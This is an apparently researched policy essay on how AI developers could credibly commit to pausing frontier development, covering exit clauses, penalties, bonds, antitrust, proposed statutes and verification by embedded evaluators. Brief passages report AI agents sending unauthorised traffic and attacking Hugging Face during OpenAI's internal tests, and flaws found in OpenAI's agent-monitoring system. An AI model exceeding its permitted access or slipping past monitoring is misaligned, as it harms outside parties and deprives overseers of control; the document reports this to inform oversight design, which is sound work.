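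If an exit clause releases the developer when the rival races, the developer never has to pause for a payoff of 1, and a penalty of more than 6 is enough to hold it to the pledge. This weaker promise can produce more pausing than an unconditional one. Suppose the penalty is 7 and the rival is equally likely to pause or race. Under an unconditional pledge, a developer that cannot see the rival's choice expects 2.5 from pausing and 3 from breaking its word, so it never pauses. With the exit clause, a developer that can see the rival's choice first pauses whenever the rival does, which is half the time.

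But this works only if someone other than the developer decides whether the rival is racing. A developer that decides for itself can claim the exception even when the rival has paused. If d is the chance that the false claim is exposed and the penalty applies, release is worth 10 − 7d, which is less than 4 only if d is above 6/7, or about 86 percent.

Version 3.0 leaves this decision to Anthropic. It also has no term that clearly covers the case worth 4 in the example, where two developers are level with each other, both their systems have failed, and both would be willing to stop. Felstead reports that Anthropic has written elsewhere that it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. By July, Anthropic had also written in its policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments don't cover, but neither statement obliges it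 to pause.

### When signatories are free to leave

An exit clause may also affect who signs. Song and Han (2025) studied this in a computer simulation in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*. In their game, two players each cooperate, defect or leave. They get 1 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If either leaves, the game ends and both get an exit payoff, σ, between 0 and 1.

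Before playing, each player decides whether to accept a commitment. It takes effect only if both accept, and each player's payoff is then reduced by ε. A strategy consists of a decision on whether to accept, an action to take if the commitment takes effect and an action to take if it doesn't. The decision has two options and each action has three, so there are 18 strategies. In a population of 100, players tend to copy those who do better.

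The freedom to leave made players slightly more willing to accept a commitment, unless the payoff for leaving was so high that the game itself became unattractive. But cooperation still fell to almost nothing once committing had even a small cost, and players mostly left instead, especially when the exit payoff was high.

Song and Han then added a reward, u, for players who kept a commitment. Under the strict rule, only players who cooperated received it. Under the flexible rule, players who left also received it, and only defectors did not. With an exit payoff of 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 under the strict rule was enough to turn a population of defectors into one that mostly cooperated.

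The difference between the rules is easiest to see for a committed player choosing between cooperating and leaving. Let p be the chance that the other player cooperates, and suppose that the other player will otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2p − 1 on average, before any reward. The flexible rule pays the reward either way, so cooperating is better than leaving only if

p > (1 + σ) / 2

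The strict rule pays only for cooperating, which lowers the requirement to

p > (1 + σ − u) / 2

With an exit payoff of 0.1 and a reward of 0.75, a player needs to be 55 percent confident in the other player under the flexible rule, but only 17.5 percent under the strict one. The flexible rule lets players accept the commitment, leave and still collect the reward without taking any risk.

However, the flexible rule often produced a higher total payoff for the population when the exit payoff was high or the reward was 0.5 or less. A small reward is not enough to get enough players to cooperate, and they then do better by leaving with 0.8 each than by defecting and getting nothing. Doubling the cost of commitment from 0.1 to 0.2 shifted the advantage back towards the strict rule.

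These results come from simulated players in a single encounter, so the exact figures mean little for companies. Leaving is also less harmful in the simulation than it would be in an AI race. A player who leaves ends the game for both players, but a developer that leaves a pause agreement can start racing, which is closer to defecting. The case for flexibility is strongest when the departing developer does something harmless, such as abandoning the failed AI model.

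A regulator that offers early approval for a training run in return for joining a pause agreement should therefore not grant the approval as soon as a developer signs. It could grant the approval once the developer has completed a required pause or abandoned the dangerous project. A developer that signed and then used an exit clause to resume training would not receive early approval.

### Coordinated pausing

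Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which one developer's failed test leads others to pause too. Felstead describes the steps:

1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
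5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

In the worked example, the third step makes pausing worth 4 instead of 1, so a penalty of more than 6 is enough for the developer whose model failed. That developer also has a reason to report the failure, because it would otherwise pause alone.

The other developers have more reason to object, since they must stop even though their own models have not failed. They may argue that their models are not similar, so the scheme needs a definition of "similar" that does not depend on their judgement. A developer that has fallen behind might also welcome a failed test, because the pause would hold back the leader. For both reasons, the developers should not run the decisive tests themselves.

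Alaga and Schuett describe several ways for developers to coordinate a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or they could sign an agreement with one another. As a middle option, each could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and call the pauses. Voluntary pausing leaves each developer free to continue. A formal agreement binds them more tightly, but it could break antitrust law as a deal among competitors to limit output. Felstead considers the auditor version easier to defend, though not free of antitrust risk.

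### A sample clause

The clause below would fit a contract between one developer and an independent assessor. The time limits are illustrative, and an annex would list the thresholds, the tests and the minimum safeguards.

| Term | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| The assessor decides whether each new model passes at fixed points in training, before internal use and before release. The developer cannot replace the assessor during a test. | The people who want to release a model judge its test. |
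| The developer pauses within a day if the assessor finds that a model has crossed a listed threshold, or cannot rule this out within 14 days. | A doubtful result counts as a pass. |
| The developer stops training the model or a stronger one, using it for research and releasing it. Isolated safety tests may continue, as may older models that have passed. | The company withholds a model from customers but uses it to build the next one. |
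| At least half the computing power this frees goes to safety work on the assessor's list. | Months pass and nobody learns anything. |
| Each activity resumes when the assessor publishes a finding that it meets the standard in force when the pause began. | The pause ends on a date regardless of progress, or the standard drops to fit the model. |
| If the assessor has not decided within 60 days of a complete application, a second named assessor decides. | A slow assessor turns a pause into a ban. |
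| The developer may resume an activity if the assessor confirms that a rival is doing the same with an equally dangerous model and weaker safeguards. The assessor has 30 days to decide, and the listed minimum safeguards still apply. | The developer excuses itself, or follows the worst rival down. |
| Changes that loosen these terms take effect after six months and never apply to a model already in training. | The developer amends its way out. |
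| Any reward for joining depends on completing a required pause or abandoning the model. | Developers sign, collect the reward and leave. |

The terms take some control away from the developer, which would probably resist those on amendment and outside judgement most. It might accept them in exchange for the exit clause, which protects it from having to pause for long while a rival openly races.

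With a penalty of 7 for breaking the contract, the developer in the worked example would keep to these terms if its rival paused, because pausing is worth 4 and breaking the contract is worth 3. If the rival instead races openly, the developer pauses for a month while the assessor confirms that the rival is racing, then releases its system without a penalty. Assuming payoffs build up evenly over a year, this is worth up to 9.25, so the developer again does better by following the contract.

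But if the rival trains in secret, the assessor may be unable to confirm it. The developer then gets only 1 by continuing to pause and 3 by breaking the contract. If it is sure enough that the rival is racing, it will break the contract even without proof.

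## Making the promise costly to break

A developer keeps the promise in the sample clause only because breaking the contract carries a penalty of 7. Someone must be able to collect that penalty, and it must stay larger than the gain from a breach as models become more valuable. Anthropic's 2023 pledge had no penalty, and the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has none either.

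### Paying now or paying later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for a political leader to make a threat or promise believable. The first is tying hands, which means creating a penalty that the leader faces only if he fails to follow through, such as the anger of voters. The second is sinking costs, which means spending money up front that he can't recover whatever he does later, for example by mobilising troops.

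The worked example shows the difference. Suppose the developer's system has failed its test and the rival pauses.

| | Value of releasing | Value of pausing |
|---|---|---|
| No cost attached | 10 | 4 |
| Tied hands: a penalty of 7 for releasing | 3 | 4 |
| Sunk cost: 7 already spent on safety research | 3 | −3 |

The penalty makes pausing the better choice for the developer, and a developer that keeps its promise never pays it. Money already spent doesn't change the choice, because releasing is still worth 6 more than pausing.

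A sunk cost can still show what kind of developer is making the promise. Suppose a regulator grants early permission for a training run, worth 3, to any developer it trusts to pause. A careful developer counts the harm to other people, so it values releasing a failed system at only 2 and would pause anyway. Moving a hundred engineers to safety research costs this developer 1, since it wants most of that research done. The same move would cost an ordinary developer 4. Only the careful developer gains by moving its engineers, so the regulator can trust a company that does so.

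But if the regulator's trust were worth 5, the ordinary developer would move its engineers too, and the regulator would learn nothing. Patell and Guest (2026) find sunk costs a poor signal for this reason in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries, which might otherwise attack first. A government that secretly planned to break this promise would gain the most from being trusted, so it would accept any sunk cost that a sincere government would.

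They are more hopeful about reducible costs, which the speaker pays in advance and recovers by keeping the promise. A developer could deposit 7 with an independent trustee, who returns it unless the developer releases a failed system. This creates the same incentive as a penalty of 7, but nobody has to collect the money from an unwilling company afterwards. An honest developer loses only what the deposit would have earned elsewhere.

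| Device | When the developer pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | After a breach, in lost trust | Customers and investors may welcome the release |
| Contract with a penalty | After a breach | The other party may waive the penalty |
| Bond held by a trustee | In advance, with a refund for keeping the promise | The sum may turn out too small |
| Liability | After harm, with or without a promise | A reckless release that happens to do no harm costs nothing |
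| Licence | After a breach, by losing permission to operate | The regulator may depend on the system too much to revoke it |
| Statute | After a breach, through a fine or an order | A later legislature can repeal it |
| Moving staff or computing power | In advance, whatever happens | The company can move them back |

Moving staff is the only pure sunk cost in the table. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and related teams, and more than 100 others are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These moves are some evidence of the company's priorities, but they do not make a later release less profitable.

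Liability is a weak way to hold a developer to its promise, because the developer pays for causing harm and not for breaking the promise. By the earlier estimate, releasing three months sooner would be worth $7.6 billion to a company like Anthropic. If the release had a 0.5 percent chance of causing a disaster, courts would have to award about $1.5 trillion for the expected award to match that gain. That was roughly Anthropic's entire value when it went public in November, and the disaster might destroy much of that value. Liability works better for smaller, more likely harms. One advantage of liability is that the claim belongs to the people harmed, so an official who wants the system released cannot simply waive it.

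### How large a penalty has to be

Let q be the chance that a developer that breaks its promise has to pay for it, F the penalty and G the gain from breaking the promise. The penalty deters a developer that cares only about its expected payoff if

q × F > G

The chance that a breach is both detected and punished is q. If an inspector would notice 80 percent of breaches and the authorities would punish half of those, q is 40 percent. In the worked example, G is 6 when the rival pauses and 9 when it races, so a penalty of 7 was enough against a pausing rival only because punishment was nearly certain.

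A regulator that can stop the release needs a smaller fine. If it catches the developer before the release has earned anything, the developer loses the gain as well as the fine. The condition becomes q × (F + G) > G, or

F > G × (1 − q) / q

| Chance of having to pay | Fine needed if the rival pauses | Fine needed if the rival races | Fine needed if the rival pauses and the regulator can stop the release |
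|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.7 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| 20% | 30 | 45 | 24 |

The power to stop a release is most valuable when detection is good. A regulator that misses four breaches out of five can rarely use that power, so deterrence must come mostly from the fine.

The EU's AI Act allows providers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or 15 million euros if that is more. Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue. Whether the fine deters a breach depends on how it compares with the extra revenue from releasing early, because the developer would earn most of its revenue whether or not it broke the rule.

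At its rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would earn about $67 billion a year, and the maximum fine of 3 percent would be $2 billion. That is about a quarter of the estimated $7.6 billion gain from releasing three months early, so the fine would not deter the release even if the company were certain to pay it. The actual maximum would be much lower because the fine is based on the previous year's turnover. If revenue kept growing by 45 percent a quarter, each year's revenue would be about 4.4 times the last, and the maximum fine would equal two and a half days of current revenue.

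The same rule could deter a company such as Google more, because it earns most of its money from other products. Three percent of its total turnover may well exceed everything a new model would bring in over three months. A fine set as a share of turnover therefore deters a diversified company more than a specialist one, although the specialist's model may be just as dangerous. The European Commission can also have a model withdrawn, but the company would keep its gains outside Europe.

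### When the gain outgrows the penalty

Patell and Guest point out that penalties are hardest to set when keeping the promise matters most. One difficulty, which they call the power shift problem, is that a country with a decisive lead in AI might break its word without fearing anyone's response, and a sum that seems enormous today might seem trivial after rapid economic growth. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States benefited.

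A developer could face a smaller version of this problem. A $10 billion bond might deter it in 2026 but be too small three years later, if its next model were worth $100 billion. The trustee could hold company shares instead of cash, since their value would rise with the company's prospects. But if a release doubled the share price, the other shareholders would be better off even after forfeiting a tenth of the company, so the trustee would have to hold a large stake.

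The second difficulty, which they call the type shift problem, is that leaders change and so do their aims. Moving engineers to safety research shows what a developer's current managers want, but a new chief executive can reverse the decision in a week. Contracts, bonds and statutes are more durable because they still apply to new leaders.

The most ambitious remedy is to remove the option of breaking the promise. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, chips might have built-in limits on what they can run, but that technology may take several more years to develop. Other countries would have to verify that the known systems complied and that no secret ones existed. The guarantee would also have to hold when an AI system helps build its successor.

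Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise would be difficult to make if other countries were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. It would be easier if they were unsure, because the promise would then only have to make a preventive war look like a bad choice. Several imperfect measures together might be enough to do that. A developer's promise to pause also does not need to convince its rivals completely. In the worked example, each developer needed to be only two-thirds confident that the other would pause.

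### Volunteers who accept punishment

Fines and orders usually apply to everyone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a softer arrangement, in which developers choose whether to make a promise and face punishment only if they break it.

In the model, two teams race for a prize. A team that takes safety precautions advances at speed 1, and a team that skips them advances at a higher speed, s. The first team to finish takes the prize, and teams that tie share it. A winner that skipped the precautions loses everything with probability p.

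When both teams skip the precautions, they win sooner but keep the prize only some of the time. They earn more per unit of time than two careful teams if s(1 − p) is above 1. A single team, facing an opponent that is equally likely to be careful or careless, does better by being careless if s(1 − p) is above one third. At a speed of 1.5, this gives the following ranges:

| Chance that a careless winner loses everything | What is best for the two teams together | What teams tend to do |
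|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip precautions | Skip precautions |
| 33% to 78% | Take precautions | Skip precautions |
| Above 78% | Take precautions | Take precautions |

Only the middle range needs regulation. Punishing every careless team would help there, but in the lowest range it would slow down teams whose risks were worth taking. A regulator often cannot tell which range a new technology is in.

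The voluntary commitment takes effect only if both teams agree to it. A team that refuses may skip precautions without punishment. If a team agrees and then skips them, the other team or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. Han and colleagues simulated populations in which teams tend to copy more successful ones. Voluntary commitments with sanctions led to more safety in the middle range than punishment alone, and they left teams free to take risks in the lowest range.

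Most teams that are willing to sign the promise stop taking precautions if their opponent refuses to sign. This gives teams a reason to sign, since a careless team that refuses loses the chance to race against a slow, careful opponent. The promise also needs enforcement. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a team loses 0.3 of its own speed to slow a cheat by 1, and another in which both lose 1. If an outside institution enforces the promise instead, the honest team doesn't lose this speed.

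The results apply to a short race in which the final prize is much larger than the income earned along the way. With more than two teams, there is no longer a range in which they take precautions on their own. More importantly, a disaster in the model ruins only the team that took the risk. If it could also kill bystanders, precautions would be worth taking at much lower levels of risk, and it would be harder to defend letting a careless team refuse the commitment.

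### From the Accord to a statute

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and lacks the sanctions that Han and colleagues found necessary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the results.

The Accord sets no penalties and no speed limit. It also does not require the companies to publish their audits, as Gan notes, so outsiders may never learn of a breach that would damage a company's reputation. In the deterrence condition, both q and F are small. In Gan's model, the laboratories therefore race as fast as before, and even a voluntary speed limit would fail because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. The audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work, but the model does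 not measure how well they would do this.

State laws, including those of New York and Illinois, are at least binding. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that several recent state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly, and argues that transparency is no longer enough. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Fines that small may be enough to make a company file a report on time, but not to make it postpone a valuable model.

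A transparency law can also encourage a company to promise less. thezvi observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's transparency law, SB 53, separate from its own safety policy. This approach lets a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the document the law enforces.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal statute that would go much further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* set out its main elements:

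- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. The government could block release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- A much more capable model could not help to develop its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend this period.
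- The government could also block the training or use of models that passed set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would choose the thresholds, and Amodei suggested no values.

Amodei wants these rules to be compulsory because a single company's defection can put the public at risk. If a law makes the rival pause too, a smaller penalty is enough to hold the developer to its promise, as with a coordinated pause. Such a law doesn't help against rivals in other countries, so Amodei wants to combine it with strict controls on chip exports to China.

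The power to block training is also easier to use than the power to suspend a product. No hospital or ministry depends on a model that does not exist yet, so the regulator has less reason to back down after a failed test. But the regulator still has to decide in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a different proposal, under which a federal centre would test models before release but could not block them. Developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement would be only as effective as the centre's staffing and tools allowed. A power to block would have a similar weakness if a missed deadline counted as approval.

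Amodei would also keep other penalties. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that complying with the statute would not protect a company from being sued. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as wanting federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. Both terms make a breach harder to forgive, because a federal government that wanted a system released would still not control private lawsuits or state penalties.

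| Device | What it requires | What a breach costs | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal controls and outside audits | Reputation, if anyone finds out | None |
| New York's law | Published safety practices | At most $1 million the first time | None |
| EU AI Act | Control of systemic risks, among other duties | Up to 3 percent of turnover, and possible withdrawal from Europe | None |
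| Amodei's proposal | Risk assessments and compulsory tests | The government can block training, internal use or release | A waiting period and capability thresholds |

The proposal faces opposition from both sides. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar considers the proposal too weak and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate.

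### Would the rules protect the leaders?

A company that asks for regulation may hope the rules will hurt its competitors more than itself. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes this accusation, and adds that the outside auditors would come from a network of organisations with close ties to Anthropic. The general concern is older than this proposal. Han and colleagues note that heavy regulation is harder on start-ups and can leave a few large companies dominating a market.

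Amodei replies that his rules would cover only frontier companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give independent reasons for a law that covers large developers instead of particular models. A legal definition based on the computing power used to train a model can soon become outdated, and the danger also depends on the software around the model. Governments already regulate banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly.

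This protects small companies that stay small, but a challenger would come under the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders. Whether that helps the leaders depends on the rule. A capability threshold stops the most advanced company first and gives its rivals time to catch up, while an equal delay for everyone keeps the leader in front. Anthropic could therefore benefit commercially from a waiting period that also made development safer.

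The accusation about auditors is easier to address through the design of the law. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests the government could run the assessments itself, which might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. An official tester could still have ties to the industry, but the public could see who had appointed it.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

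A developer that decides on its own to pause faces little risk under American antitrust law. The relevant section of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and a company acting alone has made no agreement. Felstead explains that the legal risk arises when competitors promise one another to pause.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, a test known as the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements without considering the justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause in developing and releasing AI models looks much like an agreement to limit output.

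Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable defence. An American engineers' association once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

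The terms that make a joint pause credible also make it legally riskier. A written trigger, a duty to notify the other developers and a penalty for leaving are all evidence of an agreement. Antitrust law therefore obstructs the most direct way for two developers to ensure that both pause.

The Accord may face a milder version of this problem, because its signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that the Justice Department already applies the rule of reason to qualifying work on standards, and argues for treating rules on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output.

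Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal order to stop are not conspiring. Regulators could also reduce the uncertainty without waiting for Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and they could use new guidelines to explain when a joint pause would be judged on its merits instead of automatically condemned.

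## Checking that a pause is being kept

A penalty deters a developer from breaking a pause only if someone is likely to notice. A rival that will pause only as long as the developer does also needs to know whether work has stopped. For most kinds of pause, outsiders cannot determine this from public information.

### What an outsider has to observe

Customers can see whether a company has released a new model, but this tells them little about whether it is still training models. A developer that has stopped training can still release models it finished earlier, and one that releases nothing may be training at full speed.

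| What the developer has stopped | What an outsider needs to see | How a breach could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Training | All the chips it owns or rents, and the jobs running on them | It trains in an undeclared data centre, or labels the work as safety research |
| Internal use of a model | Records of every model that staff and AI agents run | Staff run the model outside the recorded systems |
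| Using a new model for research | Which model writes the code and runs the experiments | Researchers use an older model trained on the new one's output |
| Release | Public products and private access for partners | Selected customers get the model quietly |

Under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, the United States and China would declare their computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training would take place in audited clusters. Counting chips is not enough, because the same chips can train a model, serve customers or do safety research.

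Establishing which model does the research is harder still. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The review also covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Someone checking a pause would need records of which work each model did, including the developer's strongest model.

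Even the developer may misread its own records. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A developer could therefore sincerely but wrongly report that its agents had stopped a forbidden kind of research.

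### How a hidden lead builds up

In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model of pacing, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In another version, firms keep each new capability internal for a fixed lag, L, during which it earns nothing, creates no danger and is invisible to the rival.

Suppose both firms are advancing at the speed of safety work, g, where full speed is 1, and one secretly switches to full speed. If its rival takes L years to find out, the cheater is by then ahead by L(1 − g) years of full-speed work. With g at 0.5 and L at one year, the lead is six months. The rival then switches to full speed too, but it moves no faster than the cheater, so it never closes the gap.

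For a constant hazard λ, breaking the pause is worth the following multiple of a firm's annual profit, counted from the date its first hidden advance comes into use:

(1 − e^(−aL)) / a + e^(−aL) / b

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. As before, r is the discount rate, and α and β measure how strongly a firm's profit responds to its own progress and its rival's. The first term covers the time when the rival is still holding back, and the second covers the race that follows. A longer lag gives the cheater more of the first period and a bigger permanent lead in the second. Pacing lasts only if this total is no more than the value of pacing, 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

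With the numbers used earlier (α = 0.30, β = 0.20, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15), the longest lags that still allow pacing are:

| Hazard of racing, a year | Longest lag | Secret lead, in full-speed work |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6% | 1 year | 6 months |
| 7% | 2 years | 1 year |
| 10% | 5.8 years | 2.9 years |

The lag affects the outcome only when the hazard is in the earlier range of 5 to 15 percent, since the firms race anyway at lower hazards and can sustain pacing at any lag when the hazard is higher. On these figures, a lag of a few months matters only when the danger barely justifies pacing. But profits in the model grow by just 10 percent a year when both firms race. If growth, the discount rate and the hazard were all five times as high, the permissible lags would be a fifth as long. At a hazard of 30 percent, pacing would then fail if firms could hide their progress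 for more than about two and a half months.

Hidden models are probably not harmless, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's internal tests. A secret race could therefore endanger the public before any rival could respond.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release. They suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten or eliminate the lag before others learn of that progress.

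### Why a pause gets harder to police

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* examines how long two countries could maintain a pause if either could secretly restart. In the scenario, they agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. One country starts six months behind the other. Both keep building data centres, and compute doubles every six months.

A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. This falls to 8.6 months if it cheats after a year and 5.7 if it cheats after two, because it restarts with far more compute. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice and respond, even though its visible lead has not changed.

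Gan gives each country the same four payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Let m be the rate per month at which inspectors discover a secret advance, and w the number of months in which a discovery still helps. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If the cheat is caught in time, its rival would restart, since racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6, and the cheat would also get 1.0. Cheating is therefore worth 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) on average. To keep this at or below 2.5, mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.

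That corresponds to a detection chance of only 32 percent. A country would gain 0.7 by cheating successfully and lose 1.5 if its rival found out, so a modest risk is enough to deter it. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

Monitoring at a rate of m discoveries a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m, while a pause raises it by 1.5 compared with a race. Neither country will accept a loss larger than that gain, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 discoveries a month. Dividing 0.383 by this limit gives a minimum response time of 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

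Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months. By then so little of the 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a secret advance could overtake it.

The countries can also agree to match their safety research and let inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the remaining risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by 32 percent. Applying the same cut to the risk in the bargaining game raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more affordable, so the agreement can last 25.5 months. The gain disappears if verifying the research raises monitoring costs by more than about 27 percent.

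| Change to the baseline | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified, matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's own cheating also gets faster as compute grows, and a year of full-speed progress is decisive | 12.4 |

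Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The baseline also treats any overtaking as decisive, but in the same simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would be overtaken and still reach the final level of capability first. A country that cared only about finishing first would therefore have no reason to fear this kind of cheating.

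Whether the agreement can hold also depends on how dangerous racing is. The bargaining game uses a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. If Gan instead uses the 80 percent from the simulation, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart isn't credible at first. Safety research lowers the risk enough to make the threat credible from month 6.1, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

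Whatever the exact dates, inspections that are frequent enough at the start of a pause may be too slow later. If inspectors take ten months to find a breach that begins in month 12, the follower will already have overtaken the leader. Inspections must also be able to find small programmes, since in Gan's calibration the follower's own research is equivalent to using 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. If the pause also limited new data centres, the time available to find a breach would shrink more slowly, because growth in compute is what shortens it.

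### What carries over to companies

Rival companies are often closer in capability than Gan's two countries, which makes a pause between them harder to police. With equal compute, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months, so the pause could not begin. Halving the monitoring cost would lower that minimum to 3.4 months and allow the pause to begin.

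If two companies are equally advanced, either one takes the lead as soon as it cheats, so a pause can hold only if a short lead gives little advantage. Under Gan's formula, an agreement between equals can last 12.4 months if a company needs a year's lead to gain a decisive advantage, but no such agreement can start if a six-month lead is enough.

Unlike countries, companies answer to a government that can make them accept inspections and punish a breach. If a company caught cheating also owed a penalty worth 2 on Gan's scale, the detection chance needed to deter it would fall from 32 to 17 percent. By Gan's formula, the follower with equal compute could then join a pause of about six months at the baseline monitoring cost. A regulator could also stop the cheater's training run, so the other company would not have to restart.

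### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The evaluators could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

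Anthropic first named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News'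 *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower agreements, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors get internal resources such as unfinished models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
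|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Four months, with scoped access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
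| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Two defined assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour | Six weeks |

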